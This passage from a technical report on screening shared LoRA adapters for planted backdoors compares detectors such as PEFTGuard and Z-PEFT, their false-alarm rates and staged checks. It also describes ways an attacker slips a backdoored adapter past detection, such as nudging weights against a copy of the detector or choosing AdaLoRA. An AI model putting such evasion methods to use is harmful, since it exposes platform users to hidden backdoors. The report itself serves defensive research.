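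The prefix test needs few reference adapters, but someone has to find or write labelled inputs for each task that adapters perform. If that took four hours per task at $50 an hour, 500 tasks would cost $100,000, about 60 times the cost of running the test on every adapter.

These figures exclude engineers' salaries. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that PEFTGuard takes substantial time to train and deploy in a completely new setting, which a platform would face whenever a popular base model came out.

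### Paying people to look at the results

A weight check produces only a score, so to find out what a flagged adapter does, someone has to load it, try inputs and perhaps write to its maker. If this takes half an hour at $50 an hour, each review costs $25. For every 1% of 100,000 adapters that a detector flags, the platform would need 500 hours of work, costing $25,000. That is about 15 times the cost of running the prefix test on all 100,000, and about 140 times the cost of running Z-PEFT on them.

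The wide search for trigger words becomes affordable at this stage. It costs $40 per adapter, a little more than the half hour of a person's time, so running it on 1,000 flagged adapters would cost $40,000, compared with $4 million for the whole site.

If a platform receives 1,000 uploads a day and its detector flags 1% of them, reviewers have ten adapters to investigate, which takes five hours and costs $250 a day. Running the prefix test on the same uploads costs $17. A slower detector that flagged half as many adapters would therefore save the platform money even if it used several times as much computing.

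## Do the checks still work on adapters unlike those they were tuned on?

The checks usually don't work on unfamiliar adapters without new tuning. Most of the near-perfect results so far come from test adapters that closely resembled the reference set, with the same base model, attacks and training settings. Shared adapters vary in all of these. When researchers changed one of these factors at a time, the scores often still ranked most backdoored adapters above most clean ones, but the original threshold no longer separated the two groups. In some tests the ranking also broke down, and with one adapter method it reversed.

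### Rank

Lelle's single-number weight check shows that a threshold can fail even when the ranking of clean and backdoored adapters stays perfect. The check scores an adapter by how much the size of its update varies from one matrix to another. The threshold, 1.052 × 10⁻⁴, came from four clean adapters of rank 16. Lelle then trained clean and backdoored adapters for the same task at ranks 8 and 32.

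| Rank | Clean scores (× 10⁻⁴) | Backdoored scores (× 10⁻⁴) | Clean adapters flagged | Backdoored adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.775 to 0.813 | 0.829 to 0.855 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 1.024 to 1.052 | 1.062 to 1.119 | 0 of 4 | 30 of 30 |
| 32 | 1.255 to 1.281 | 1.304 to 1.343 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

At each rank, every backdoored adapter scored higher than every clean one, so the AUC is 1.0 in all three rows. But scores rise with rank for both clean and backdoored adapters. Both groups score below the threshold at rank 8, so the check flags none of them, and above it at rank 32, so it flags them all.

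The AUC doesn't change because it depends only on how the adapters rank against one another. Adding the same amount to every score would leave it at 1.0 but could make a fixed threshold useless. An AUC of 1.0 means that some threshold perfectly separates the backdoored adapters from the clean ones in that group, but finding it takes labelled adapters from the same group.

A site's uploads vary in rank, and pooling different ranks also makes the score worse at placing backdoored adapters above clean ones. The table has 10 clean and 36 backdoored adapters, which make 360 pairs of one clean and one backdoored adapter. The backdoored adapter scores higher in only 249 of these pairs, an AUC of 0.69, because a clean rank-32 adapter outscores every backdoored adapter of rank 8 or 16.

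This check is easy to fix by setting a separate threshold for each rank, since an adapter's configuration file lists its rank. Thresholds of 0.813 at rank 8 and 1.281 at rank 32 would perfectly separate the backdoored adapters from the clean ones, though each threshold is based on only three clean adapters. Lelle also suggests adjusting the statistic for rank but has not worked out how.

Changes in rank affect the larger classifiers much less. Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on rank-256 adapters and tested it at eight other ranks from 8 to 2,048. Its lowest accuracy was 96%, at rank 2,048. Pitzalis and colleagues left out one rank at a time when training Z-PEFT. Its AUC on the missing rank was at least 0.98 up to rank 1,024 and 0.96 at 2,048. Both tests used a single attack on a single base model, so they show that a change of rank alone need not break a detector, but they don't cover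 an unfamiliar rank combined with an unfamiliar attack.

### Attack type

Detection worsened far more when the attack was unfamiliar. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on one of the four PADBench attacks on news-sorting adapters and tested it on all four. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then AUC.

| Trained on | Tested on InsertSent | Tested on RIPPLES | Tested on Syntactic | Tested on StyleBkd |
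|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent (fixed sentence) | 98%, 0.996 | 54%, 0.851 | 54%, 0.892 | 64%, 0.965 |
| RIPPLES (rare word) | 50%, 0.670 | 100%, 1.000 | 50%, 0.722 | 50%, 0.662 |
| Syntactic (sentence structure) | 61%, 0.845 | 57%, 0.828 | 99%, 0.998 | 95%, 0.986 |
| StyleBkd (biblical style) | 50%, 0.718 | 50%, 0.795 | 50%, 0.849 | 100%, 1.000 |

Half of the test adapters are clean, so a classifier that gives every adapter the same label has an accuracy of exactly 50%. This almost certainly explains the six cells at 50%. With the StyleBkd classifier and Syntactic adapters, for example, a backdoored adapter still scored higher than a clean one 85% of the time, but all the scores fell on one side of the cut-off. A platform using this classifier would have flagged either every adapter or none, and the published figures don't show which.

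The classifier places its cut-off between the clean and backdoored adapters it trained on. If a new attack leaves a weaker mark on the weights, its adapters can score higher than clean ones but still fall below the cut-off. Someone with labelled examples of the new attack could move the cut-off, but a platform facing an unknown attack has no such examples.

Classifiers seem to transfer better between attacks with similar triggers. Syntactic and StyleBkd both rewrite the whole text, and a classifier trained on Syntactic detected StyleBkd with 95% accuracy. RIPPLES inserts one rare word, and a classifier trained on it ranked the other attacks poorly. But a classifier trained on StyleBkd did much worse on Syntactic adapters than the Syntactic classifier did on StyleBkd adapters, so a platform can't assume that a classifier trained on one attack will detect similar ones.

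Training on several attacks at once improved detection of an attack left out of training. Sun and colleagues trained on three of the four attacks, using contrastive learning, which teaches the classifier to place adapters with the same label close together. They then averaged the weights of three such classifiers. On the attack left out, accuracy rose to between 90% and 95% and the AUC to between 0.92 and 0.99. In three of the four combinations, accuracy on the attacks used in training was 93% to 95%, a little below that of a classifier trained for one attack.

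Z-PEFT gave similar results at lower cost. With one training attack, its average AUC on the others was 0.872, against 0.815 for PEFTGuard. (Pitzalis and colleagues appear to have copied PEFTGuard's results with the training and test attacks swapped. Swapping them back changes which pairs Z-PEFT wins, but it still wins 8 of 12, and the averages stay the same.) With three training attacks, its AUC averaged 0.943:

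| Attack left out of training | Z-PEFT's AUC |
|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.949 |
| RIPPLES | 0.926 |
| Syntactic | 0.910 |
| StyleBkd | 0.989 |

Pitzalis's group compared this with a PEFTGuard classifier that averaged 0.840 after they stopped its training at 24 hours. But the averaged classifiers that Sun and colleagues trained for the same task had a mean AUC of 0.96. On the published numbers, Z-PEFT is faster but not more accurate.

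All four attacks, however, share a base model and a news-sorting task, and make the adapter answer "World". Z-PEFT did much worse on a backdoor that was less like its training examples. Pitzalis and colleagues trained it on a wide collection of Llama-2-7B adapters but left out the group whose trigger is "SolidGoldMagikarp" and whose backdoor writes toxic text. The AUC on that group was 0.635, which means a random clean adapter was rated more suspicious than a random backdoored one more than a third of the time. The training collection did include another attack that produces toxic text, with a different trigger. When Z-PEFT was also trained on examples from the "SolidGoldMagikarp" group, its AUC there was 1.0.

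### Base model

Lelle's weight check failed on a larger model from the same family. The AUC of its best statistic fell from 1.0 on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen to 0.65 on the 7-billion-parameter one. In units of 10⁻⁴, the four clean adapters scored between 0.578 and 0.632, and the 19 backdoored ones between 0.573 and 0.642. More than half of the backdoored adapters scored below the highest clean one, so no threshold would have worked well.

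The cause was the random seed, the number that determines an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training examples. The check was separating adapters by seed. All the adapters trained with seed 1, clean or backdoored, scored between 0.573 and 0.600, and all those trained with seed 42 scored between 0.623 and 0.642.

In Lelle's tests, poisoning raised the score by about four standard deviations of the clean scores on the smaller model, but by about a quarter of a standard deviation on the larger one. Training more clean adapters would therefore not fix the check. It would give a more accurate estimate of the spread and probably raise the threshold. None of the 19 statistics Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70 on the larger model, and the best caught 9 of 19 backdoored adapters without flagging any clean ones.

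On Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, the original statistic had an AUC of 0.56, but the average size of the updates perfectly separated three clean adapters from three backdoored ones. This is weak evidence that the method can work on this model with a different statistic. With three of each, a meaningless statistic would rank all the backdoored adapters on top once in 20 tries, and Lelle had many statistics to choose from. A checker would also need to know which statistic to use before knowing which adapters are backdoored.

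Sun and colleagues mention shrinking the updates for different models to a common size so that one PEFTGuard classifier can be trained on all of them, instead of a new one for every model size. They say detection stayed strong but give no figures, and they leave open whether the classifier would work on a model missing from the training set.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fitted a separate detector for each base model, so their results don't show that a detector fitted to one model works on another. When they tested each statistic alone, they found that a high value could indicate a backdoored adapter for one model and a clean adapter for another. A detector moved between those models could therefore rank some adapters backwards.

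### Behavioural thresholds

The threshold for Lelle's prefix test, an outlier gap of 0.025, has held up better across base models. It was set on Qwen but correctly classified all four adapters on Llama 3.2 1B, where the gap was 0.012 for the clean adapter and 0.168, 0.589 and 0.603 for the three backdoored ones.

Unlike weight norms, gaps can be compared directly across model sizes and adapter ranks, because a gap is a difference between two success rates. But Lelle tested only one clean adapter on Llama and one on the larger Qwen, so other clean adapters for those models could have gaps above 0.025.

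The test still depends on having a suitable prefix. It succeeded on Llama partly because the backdoor there had become tied to "per", which begins many of the phrases in Lelle's set. Removing every RFC citation left the scores almost unchanged, since 9 of the 25 remaining prefixes began with the same letters. The backdoor with the "system override" trigger, described earlier, had no such overlap, and the outlier gap did not distinguish its adapters from a clean one.

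### Adapter method

The checks still work well on most variants of LoRA. A PEFTGuard classifier trained only on ordinary LoRA adapters had an accuracy of at least 99% on QLoRA, LoRA+ and DoRA. Z-PEFT was tested on each method after training on the others, and had an AUC of at least 0.99 on LoRA, QLoRA, LoRA+ and DoRA.

Both detectors ranked AdaLoRA adapters backwards.

| Detector | AUC on AdaLoRA, none in training | Accuracy | AUC on AdaLoRA, some in training |
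|---|---|---|---|
| PEFTGuard | 0.000 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Z-PEFT | 0.263 | 29% | 1.0 |

An AUC of zero means every clean adapter scored higher than every backdoored one. Reversing the scores would give perfect detection, but a checker would need to test labelled AdaLoRA adapters to know this, and could train on them instead.

The reversal probably has to do with how AdaLoRA reshapes the singular values that Z-PEFT measures. AdaLoRA writes the update as PΛQ, where Λ holds the strength of each direction, and changes the rank of each matrix during training according to which directions matter most. The AdaLoRA backdoors in PADBench also worked only 11% of the time, so these adapters differ from the others in more than their method.

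AdaLoRA is rare among shared adapters, and a platform can usually identify it from the configuration file and set those uploads aside. An attacker who knew that a detector was weak on AdaLoRA could choose it to avoid being caught, so a platform shouldn't pass these adapters just because they get low scores.

### Weights altered to evade the detector

An attacker can also deliberately make an adapter unlike the reference set. Sun and colleagues tested this on movie-review adapters, giving the attacker a copy of the detector that was trained on the same data with the same settings. The attacker changed the adapter's weights in small steps, each in the direction that made the adapter look cleaner to the copy, and then submitted the result to the real detector.

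| Change to the weights | Backdoored adapters that evaded PEFTGuard | Accuracy on ordinary reviews | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 97% | 100% |
| Random noise, moderate | 0% | 95% | 99% |
| Targeted steps, medium | 65% | 97% | 79% |
| Targeted steps, large | 100% | 97% | 46% |

Targeted changes got past the detector, but random noise never did, even when it was strong enough to ruin the adapter's performance on ordinary tasks. Sun and colleagues conclude that evading detection has a large downside for the attacker, because it weakens the adapter and its backdoor.

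Their own figures suggest the attacker loses less. In the last row, the adapters still sorted ordinary reviews as well as before. The attack success rate averaged 46%, but its standard deviation was 0.48, close to the largest possible for a number between 0 and 1. This happens when most values are near 0 or 1, so nearly half of the altered adapters probably kept a backdoor that worked almost every time. An attacker can test each adapter and upload one whose backdoor still works.

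The attack needs a close copy of the detector. PADBench is public, so anyone can build a copy of a detector trained only on it. A detector trained on a platform's own private reference set would be harder to copy. No one has published a test of this kind on the other three weight checks. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect that an attacker could train the backdoor to spread across many directions, which would weaken the concentration their check relies on.

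### Size or shape

Lelle disagrees with Puertolas Merenciano's group over whether a backdoor shows in the size of the updates or in their shape, meaning how unevenly their strength is spread over the directions. The table compares one statistic of each kind, each used alone.

| Study and base model | AUC of size (Frobenius norm) | AUC of shape (entropy) |
|---|---|---|
| Lelle, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.98 | 0.81 |
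| Lelle, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Lelle, Llama 3.2 1B | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | 0.57 | 0.82 |

Lelle's figures are averages over all the changed matrices. The other group's figures are averages of four AUCs, one for each attention projection at layer 21, counted in whichever direction gives the higher value.

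Lelle goes too far in calling the idea of a dominant direction "decisively rejected". Entropy, which also measures concentration, was lower in the backdoored adapters, and its AUC was 0.92 in the feed-forward matrices alone. So the shape of the updates did help distinguish backdoored adapters, though less well than their size did.

The choice of clean adapters may explain much of the remaining difference. Lelle trained all the clean ones on the same data with the same settings, so little except the seed and the backdoor could change the size of the updates. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrated on clean adapters for many tasks. Updates for different tasks vary widely in size, so a small increase from a backdoor would be hard to detect. Measures of shape would be affected less because scaling the whole update doesn't change them. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but Z-PEFT's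 results are consistent with it. Its reference set covers many tasks and ranks, and it relied more on measures of shape than on norms.

Shared adapters do many different jobs, so size alone will probably work badly as a check for platforms. No single measure of shape is a safe replacement, because the best one differed by model. In tests by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, it was concentration for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma.

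### A check that failed on another group's adapters

Pitzalis and colleagues tested the check from Puertolas Merenciano's group on the PADBench news adapters and found it no better than guessing. Its AUC averaged 0.48 across pairs of different attacks and 0.47 when it was trained on three attacks and tested on a fourth.

The check hardly worked on these adapters even when the training and test adapters had the same attack. The AUC was 0.45 for RIPPLES, 0.41 for Syntactic and 0.64 for StyleBkd, so unfamiliar attacks weren't the main problem.

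Pitzalis's group describes the earlier five-number version of the check, not the current one with 20 numbers, so the result doesn't show that the current version fails. PADBench can't fully test the current version because the benchmark's adapters have only query and value updates, so half of the 20 numbers would be missing.

Another difference, more worrying for real use, is that the adapters Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained appear to have changed only layer 21, so any backdoor had to be there, while the PADBench adapters change all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B. Z-PEFT found a strong signal in the same PADBench files by examining every layer and attention head separately, but the sum of the updates at one layer didn't reveal it.

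### Why clean reference sets are missing

All of these failures come from the reference set. A checker could correct most of the thresholds with enough clean adapters like the one under test, but those are hard to collect for several reasons.

Outsiders cannot confirm that an uploaded adapter is clean, because its maker rarely publishes the training data. The base model's name may also be missing or wrong, as it was for many of the Hugging Face adapters described earlier. In a reference set of four, one mislabelled adapter can move the threshold a long way.

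Adapters also come in too many configurations for a platform to train reference adapters for each one. A platform covering 30 base models, four ranks and three choices of which matrices to change would have 360 combinations. At 500 reference adapters each, it would have to train 180,000, which would cost about $120,000 at the 67 cents per adapter assumed in the previous section. This count leaves out the learning rate, the length of training and the amount of data, which can all change the size of an update and which many uploaders don't record. Lelle didn't vary the length of training or the choice of matrices, so their effect on that check is unknown.

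Some adapters no longer exist as separate files. If someone merges an adapter into its base model and uploads the result, a checker has to recover the update by subtracting the original weights:

ΔW = W_merged − W₀

Subtracting the base model's weights from a merged model recovers the adapter's update, apart from rounding errors, if the checker knows exactly which base model the uploader used. If the uploader merged two adapters, the subtraction gives only the sum of their updates. Two rank-16 updates can add up to an update of rank 32, and a clean one could partly hide the marks of a backdoored one. If the base model is unknown, the checker can only test the merged model's behaviour.

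### Three ways to fill the gap

The most direct remedy is to build a separate reference set for each configuration. Lelle's results at ranks 8 and 32 suggest that this can make a failed threshold work again. It is practical for the most common combinations but leaves rare ones without a check. It also can't help when the statistic itself stops working, as it did on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen.

A second approach, which Pitzalis and colleagues used, is to train one detector on as many kinds of adapter as possible, so that no one has to choose the right detector for each upload. But adding variety to the training set had mixed effects on how well the detector caught attacks that the set left out.

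| Group left out of training | AUC with a narrow training set | AUC with the full mixed collection |
|---|---|---|
| StyleBkd | 0.959 | 0.998 |
| RIPPLES | 0.872 | 0.941 |
| InsertSent | 0.952 | 0.936 |
| Syntactic | 0.996 | 0.878 |
| Manchester United trigger, rank 256 | 1.000 | 0.887 |

In the first four rows, the narrow set is the single attack that gave the best result, which nobody could identify in advance. In the last row, it is the same attack at other ranks. A mixed detector is still more realistic for a platform because it doesn't depend on guessing the attack. Its results on unfamiliar adapters range from excellent to poor, and a platform can't tell from the score which to expect.

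A careful user has a third option, which is to train a few clean adapters that match the suspect one. The user copies the base model, rank and list of changed matrices from the configuration file, finds public data for the advertised task, and trains with several seeds. This suits a check like Lelle's, which needs no backdoored examples. But if the user trains only four clean adapters and sets the threshold at their highest score, another clean adapter from the same process would have about a one in five chance of exceeding it. A stranger's adapter comes from a different process. If its maker trained ten times longer or on ten times as much data, its updates may be larger for that reason alone.

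With any of these remedies, a detector should be able to return "not checked". A platform can compare an upload's base model, rank, method and changed matrices with those of the adapters in the reference set before computing a score. If they don't match, a low score is not evidence that the adapter is clean.

### Adapters that people actually uploaded

Researchers trained every adapter used to test the four weight checks. Pitzalis and colleagues acknowledge that PADBench can't represent the full variety of adapters found in practice and that naturally occurring backdoors might look different.

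Liu and Zhang's scan of image adapters, described earlier, flagged about 11% of real uploads but none of the clean adapters that the researchers had trained. A few of the flagged uploads could have had backdoors, but a false positive rate measured only on adapters the researchers trained themselves can probably be far too low.

A platform could run a similar test without knowing which uploads are clean, by scoring a few thousand random uploads and counting the flags. If a check flagged 30% of them, its threshold would be wrong, because nobody expects 30% of shared adapters to have backdoors. If it flagged almost none, it might be working well, or it might be missing backdoors, as Lelle's threshold did at rank 8. To find out, the platform would have to train some backdoored adapters with the same variety of models, ranks and settings as its uploads and see how many the check caught.

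## How many false alarms would a platform face, and how could it sort them?

On a site with 100,000 adapters, 10 of them backdoored, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean adapters would raise about 1,000 false alarms while finding at most 10 backdoors. Published results don't yet support assuming a rate that low. Of the detectors described so far, only Liu and Zhang's scan for image adapters has a measured false positive rate on adapters uploaded by strangers, and its stricter setting flagged 5% of them.

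### What zero false positives proves

Several detectors have flagged none of the clean adapters in their tests. How much this proves depends on how many clean adapters there were.

Suppose a detector wrongly flags a share p of all clean adapters. It passes one randomly chosen clean adapter with probability 1 − p, and it passes n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual standard, a test rules out any value of p that would have made its result less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives is the one for which

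(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking the nth root of both sides gives 1 − p = 0.05^(1/n), so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A detector that wrongly flags 5.8% of clean adapters still has a one in 20 chance of flagging none in a test of 50. This rate is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), where n is the number of clean adapters tested. When n is more than about 30, 3/n gives nearly the same answer.

| Test in which no clean adapter was flagged | Clean adapters | Highest rate the test leaves open | False alarms that rate would cause on 100,000 clean adapters |
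|---|---|---|---|
| Lelle, prefix test on the larger Qwen | 1 | 95% | 95,000 |
| Lelle, weight check | 4 | 53% | 53,000 |
| Microsoft's trigger scanner | 13 | 21% | 21,000 |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, each model family | 50 | 5.8% | 5,800 |
| Liu and Zhang, adapters they trained themselves | 720 | 0.42% | 420 |

These are upper limits, and the true rates could be much lower. But the formula assumes that the test adapters are a random sample of those the detector will screen, and none of these tests used a random sample. Lelle's four clean adapters were all trained on the same 546 prompts. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' 50 clean test adapters were trained on four public datasets, each of which was also used to train clean adapters for calibration.

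Liu and Zhang found that the scan flagged none of the 720 adapters they trained but 11% of popular public ones at the same thresholds, more than 25 times the limit in the last row.

Showing that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 0.1% requires testing it on 2,995 clean adapters with no false alarms. A single false alarm raises the requirement to about 4,700. The detector's true rate would have to be well under 0.1% to have a good chance of passing, because a detector with a true rate of 0.05% would flag at least one of the 2,995 adapters about 78% of the time.

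A platform's own collection is a better source of clean adapters than training new ones. Training 3,000 would cost about $2,000 at the 67 cents each assumed earlier, but they would resemble one another more than real uploads do. If 10 in 100,000 uploads are backdoored, about three quarters of random samples of 3,000 contain no backdoored adapters. The platform can therefore treat the whole sample as clean and have a reviewer check whatever the detector flags.

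A platform can also set the false positive rate in advance through its choice of threshold. Liu and Zhang set theirs at the 90th percentile of the scores of clean reference adapters, so the scan should flag about 10% of clean adapters. A platform that wanted a rate of 0.1% would need the 99.9th percentile, which it can't estimate from fewer than about 1,000 reference adapters. With 200, the highest threshold it could estimate is the top score in the set, which about 1 in 201 new clean adapters from the same source would exceed.

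### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose the site with 100,000 adapters, 10 of them backdoored, uses a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

- It flags 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 backdoored adapters on average.
- It flags 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 clean adapters.
- The share of flags that are correct is 9.5 ÷ 1,009.5, or 0.94%.

Calculating with odds gives the same result. Before the scan, the odds that a given adapter is backdoored are about 1 to 10,000. A flag multiplies these odds by the recall divided by the false positive rate, which is 95 here, raising them to about 1 to 105. The flagged adapter is much more likely to be backdoored than it was before the scan, but it is still very probably clean.

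The table shows the share of correct flags for other base rates and false positive rates, with recall fixed at 95%.

| False positive rate | 10 backdoored in 100,000 | 100 backdoored | 1,000 backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 9% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 49% | 90% | 99% |

If 10 adapters are backdoored, about half of a detector's flags will be correct only if its false positive rate is as low as the base rate, 0.01%. Confirming a rate that low would require testing the detector on about 30,000 clean adapters.

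At 1,000 uploads a day, the 1% detector would send reviewers ten adapters a day, and one of them would be backdoored about every ten or eleven days. If each review costs $25, as assumed earlier, the platform would spend about $2,700 for every backdoor it found. Reviewers would also see about a hundred harmless adapters for each backdoored one, so they could easily approve the backdoored one by mistake.

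A low base rate also changes which threshold is best. Liu and Zhang tried three on their 840 backdoored and 840 public adapters.

| Share of clean reference adapters above the threshold | Backdoored adapters flagged | Public adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 812 | 122 |
| 10% | 811 | 92 |
| 5% | 708 | 44 |

In this test, the strictest threshold looks like a poor choice because it misses 103 more backdoored adapters to avoid 48 false alarms. On a site with 10 backdoored adapters in 100,000, switching to it would miss about one more backdoored adapter and avoid 5,700 false alarms. The loosest threshold is a poor choice in either setting, since it caught one more backdoored adapter but raised 30 more false alarms.

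### How common backdoored adapters are

The rate of 10 backdoored adapters in 100,000 is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real rate. Researchers trained the backdoored adapters they tested themselves, so their results can't be used to estimate how common such adapters are among uploads.

According to Mada, the attack "has already happened in the wild", but the example is PoisonGPT, a demonstration that put a full model, not an adapter, on a public hub. The model was altered to give false answers and looked just like the real one. Researchers have publicly shared many adapters with learned backdoors for testing, including the 7,400 in PADBench. A platform could use these to measure its detector's recall, but not to learn about attackers.

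The rate of malicious code in shared models gives a rough comparison for learned backdoors. Düzgün found five malicious models in 3.27 million repositories, or about one in 650,000. DEVOPSdigest's *JFrog Integrates with Hugging Face* reports that JFrog's scans of Hugging Face found 25 previously unknown malicious models. The site had roughly 1.4 million repositories at the time, so the rate was about one in 56,000. At that rate, 100,000 adapters would include about two malicious ones. Learned backdoors could be rarer, since they take more work to exploit than a program that runs on loading. They could also be more common, since scanners find and remove some malicious code, while no platform documents a search for learned backdoors.

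Africa and colleagues come closest to a direct estimate. They examined the training records of 13,224 image adapters for four signs that match published recipes for planting a backdoor:

- a rare or made-up trigger word (12.4%)
- a rare trigger word that appears with only a minority of the training images (1.9%)
- regularization, which means training on extra ordinary images so that the adapter behaves normally without the trigger (1.6%)
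- training of the text encoder as well as the part that draws the picture (49.5%)

Only 22 adapters, or 0.17%, combined a rare trigger with regularization. Some of these may be harmless, because an honest maker who wants an adapter to draw one particular dog, and only when asked, might use the same recipe. The count may also miss backdoored adapters, since most adapters lack detailed records and an attacker can delete or edit them. Even if all 22 were backdoored, the detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would be correct in only one of every seven flags among adapters like these.

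A platform can't estimate the base rate by counting flags, because a small error in the estimated false positive rate would hide the backdoored adapters. Ten of them add 9.5 flags to about 1,000, but the count would drop by 50 if the true false positive rate were 0.95% instead of 1%. Reviewers would have to investigate the flagged adapters, which for a random sample of 30,000 would mean about 300 reviews, costing $7,500. If they found no backdoors, the earlier formula would put the share of adapters that have a detectable backdoor below 0.01%. If recall were only 50%, the limit on all backdoored adapters would be 0.02%.

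A platform could start with the 92 uploads that Liu and Zhang flagged. The researchers counted them all as false alarms, but their scan also lists suspicious words for each adapter. Testing five words per adapter would mean generating pictures with 460 words, which would take less than an afternoon.

### Flagging an adapter if either check fires

Lelle's detector combines the weight check and the prefix test. It flags an adapter with a weight score above 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ or an outlier gap above 0.025.

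The prefix test and the weight check are worth joining because they fail in different ways. Unlike the weight check, the prefix test needs a phrase that resembles the trigger. When Lelle removed every RFC citation from the prefix set, at least one of the prefix test's two scores missed six of the 30 backdoored adapters. The weight check caught all six, though one of them exceeded its threshold by less than 1%.

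The combined rule classified all 34 of Lelle's adapters correctly, but so did the weight check alone, with the same threshold. This result therefore can't show that combining the checks works better than using the weight check alone.

The rule also raises a false alarm whenever either check does. At rank 32, Lelle's weight threshold flags every adapter, so the combined rule would too, whatever the prefix test found. At rank 8, the weight check flags nothing, so the combined rule would be no better than the prefix test alone.

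More generally, if two checks wrongly flag shares f₁ and f₂ of clean adapters and their errors are independent, flagging on either gives a false positive rate of

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂),

which is nearly f₁ + f₂ when both are small. Two checks at 1% give 1.99%. Recall rises by the same formula, so checks with recall of 95% and 90% together catch 99.5%.

A platform can hold the false positive rate steady by making each check stricter. Liu and Zhang's scan does this for adapters that change both the text encoder and the part that generates the image. It converts each part's score into a percentile among clean reference adapters and keeps the higher of the two. Flagging every adapter in the top 10% on either part would flag 19% of clean adapters if the errors were independent. Liu and Zhang instead set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the combined scores, which lowers the rate to about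 10% but requires a part to look more unusual before the scan flags the adapter.

### Running the second check only on flagged adapters

Alternatively, a platform can run the second check only on adapters that the first has flagged, and act only if both flag them. This reduces both false alarms and recall. If the checks' errors are independent, the rates multiply, so two checks that each wrongly flag 1% of clean adapters together wrongly flag 0.01%, and checks with 95% and 90% recall have a combined recall of 85.5%.

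The table applies both rules to the same 100,000 adapters. The third column shows what happens when the errors overlap.

| Rule | Backdoored adapters caught, of 10 | Clean adapters flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Either check | 9.95 | 1,990 | 0.5% |
| Both checks, independent errors | 8.55 | 10 | 46% |
| Both checks, second repeats 30% of the first's false alarms | 8.55 | 300 | 3% |
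| Both checks, second repeats all of them | 8.55 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

The either-check rule suits someone deciding whether to install one adapter, for whom a false alarm does little harm. A platform that has to review every flag would probably prefer the staged rule, since it would lose about one backdoor in ten but avoid up to 99% of the reviews.

Staging is also cheaper. Under the either-check rule, the platform has to run the prefix test on nearly every adapter, at about $1,700 for 100,000, while under the staged rule it runs the test on 1,000, for about $17. This low cost lets the platform loosen the first check. If the weight check flagged 10% of clean adapters, the prefix test would cost $170, and about 100 false alarms would remain if the two checks' errors were independent. But loosening only helps if it catches more backdoored adapters. In Liu and Zhang's test, moving from the top 5%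 to the top 10% caught 103 more, but moving on to the top 15% caught only one more.

Lelle recommends the same order for a different reason. A weight check shows only that an adapter is unusual, and the prefix test can then show which phrases it reacts to. *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, published by the security company CrowdStrike on 16 November 2026, also presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoored LoRAs before deployment.

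For image adapters, the second stage could test the five most suspicious words that Liu and Zhang's scan returns. A platform could generate four pictures with each word and use an image-recognition program to check for content that the prompt didn't request. At the three seconds per picture assumed earlier, this would take a minute of GPU time and cost about 3 cents per adapter, or $370 for the roughly 11,000 adapters that the scan would flag among 100,000.

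At that price, a platform might skip the threshold and test the top five words for every adapter, for about $3,300. For one attack, VillanDiffusion, the scan flagged only 80% of the backdoored adapters, but the top five words included all or part of the trigger for 98% of them, so the threshold was excluding adapters whose trigger the scan had already found. The image-recognition program would also make mistakes on 2 million pictures, so a person would still have to look at some of them.

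### Why multiplying error rates needs independence

The false positive rate of two staged checks is

f₁ × (the share of clean adapters flagged by the first check that the second also flags).

Multiplying f₁ by f₂ gives the share of clean adapters that both checks flag only if clean adapters flagged by the first check are as likely as other clean adapters to be flagged by the second. Without evidence for this, a platform can count only on the combined rate being no higher than the lower of f₁ and f₂.

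False alarms from different checks are likely to overlap, because a clean adapter trained for a long time on a narrow subject may both have an unusual weight update and respond oddly to unfamiliar phrases. Advertised trigger words could have a similar effect on image adapters. Liu and Zhang built a version of their scan that examines one prompt at a time. Its recall was at least 94% in 13 of 15 attack settings but only 69% and 76% in the other two, mainly because the adapters' ordinary activation words also drew strong responses. A picture test that uses the same suspicious words could repeat the scan's mistakes.

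Across the 34 adapters, Lelle found a rank correlation of 0.74 between the weight score and the outlier gap, where 1 would mean that both checks put the adapters in the same order. But 30 of the 34 were backdoored, so the correlation probably reflects stronger backdoors raising both scores. False alarms depend on how closely the checks agree on clean adapters, and four clean adapters are too few to measure that.

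Overlap affects recall in the opposite way. If both checks tend to catch the same strong backdoors and miss the same weak ones, the staged rule catches more than the 85.5% that multiplication gives, and the either-check rule catches less than 99.5%.

A platform could measure fairly cheaply how often both tests flag the same clean adapters. At a 1% flag rate, the weight check would flag about 300 of 30,000 uploads, nearly all of them clean. Running the prefix test on those 300 would cost about $5. If it flagged 3 of them, the two tests' errors would look close to independent. If it flagged 90, running the tests in stages would remove only 70% of the false alarms.

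It also helps if the second check uses a different kind of evidence, because two statistics computed from the same matrices are likely to share mistakes. An uploader's history should be closer to independent, since it has little to do with the numbers in an adapter file. Protect AI, for instance, found accounts that imitate well-known organizations, such as "facebook-llama". A new account with a borrowed name isn't proof of a backdoor, but it is a good reason to review that account's flagged adapter before the others.

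### What a platform can do with a flag

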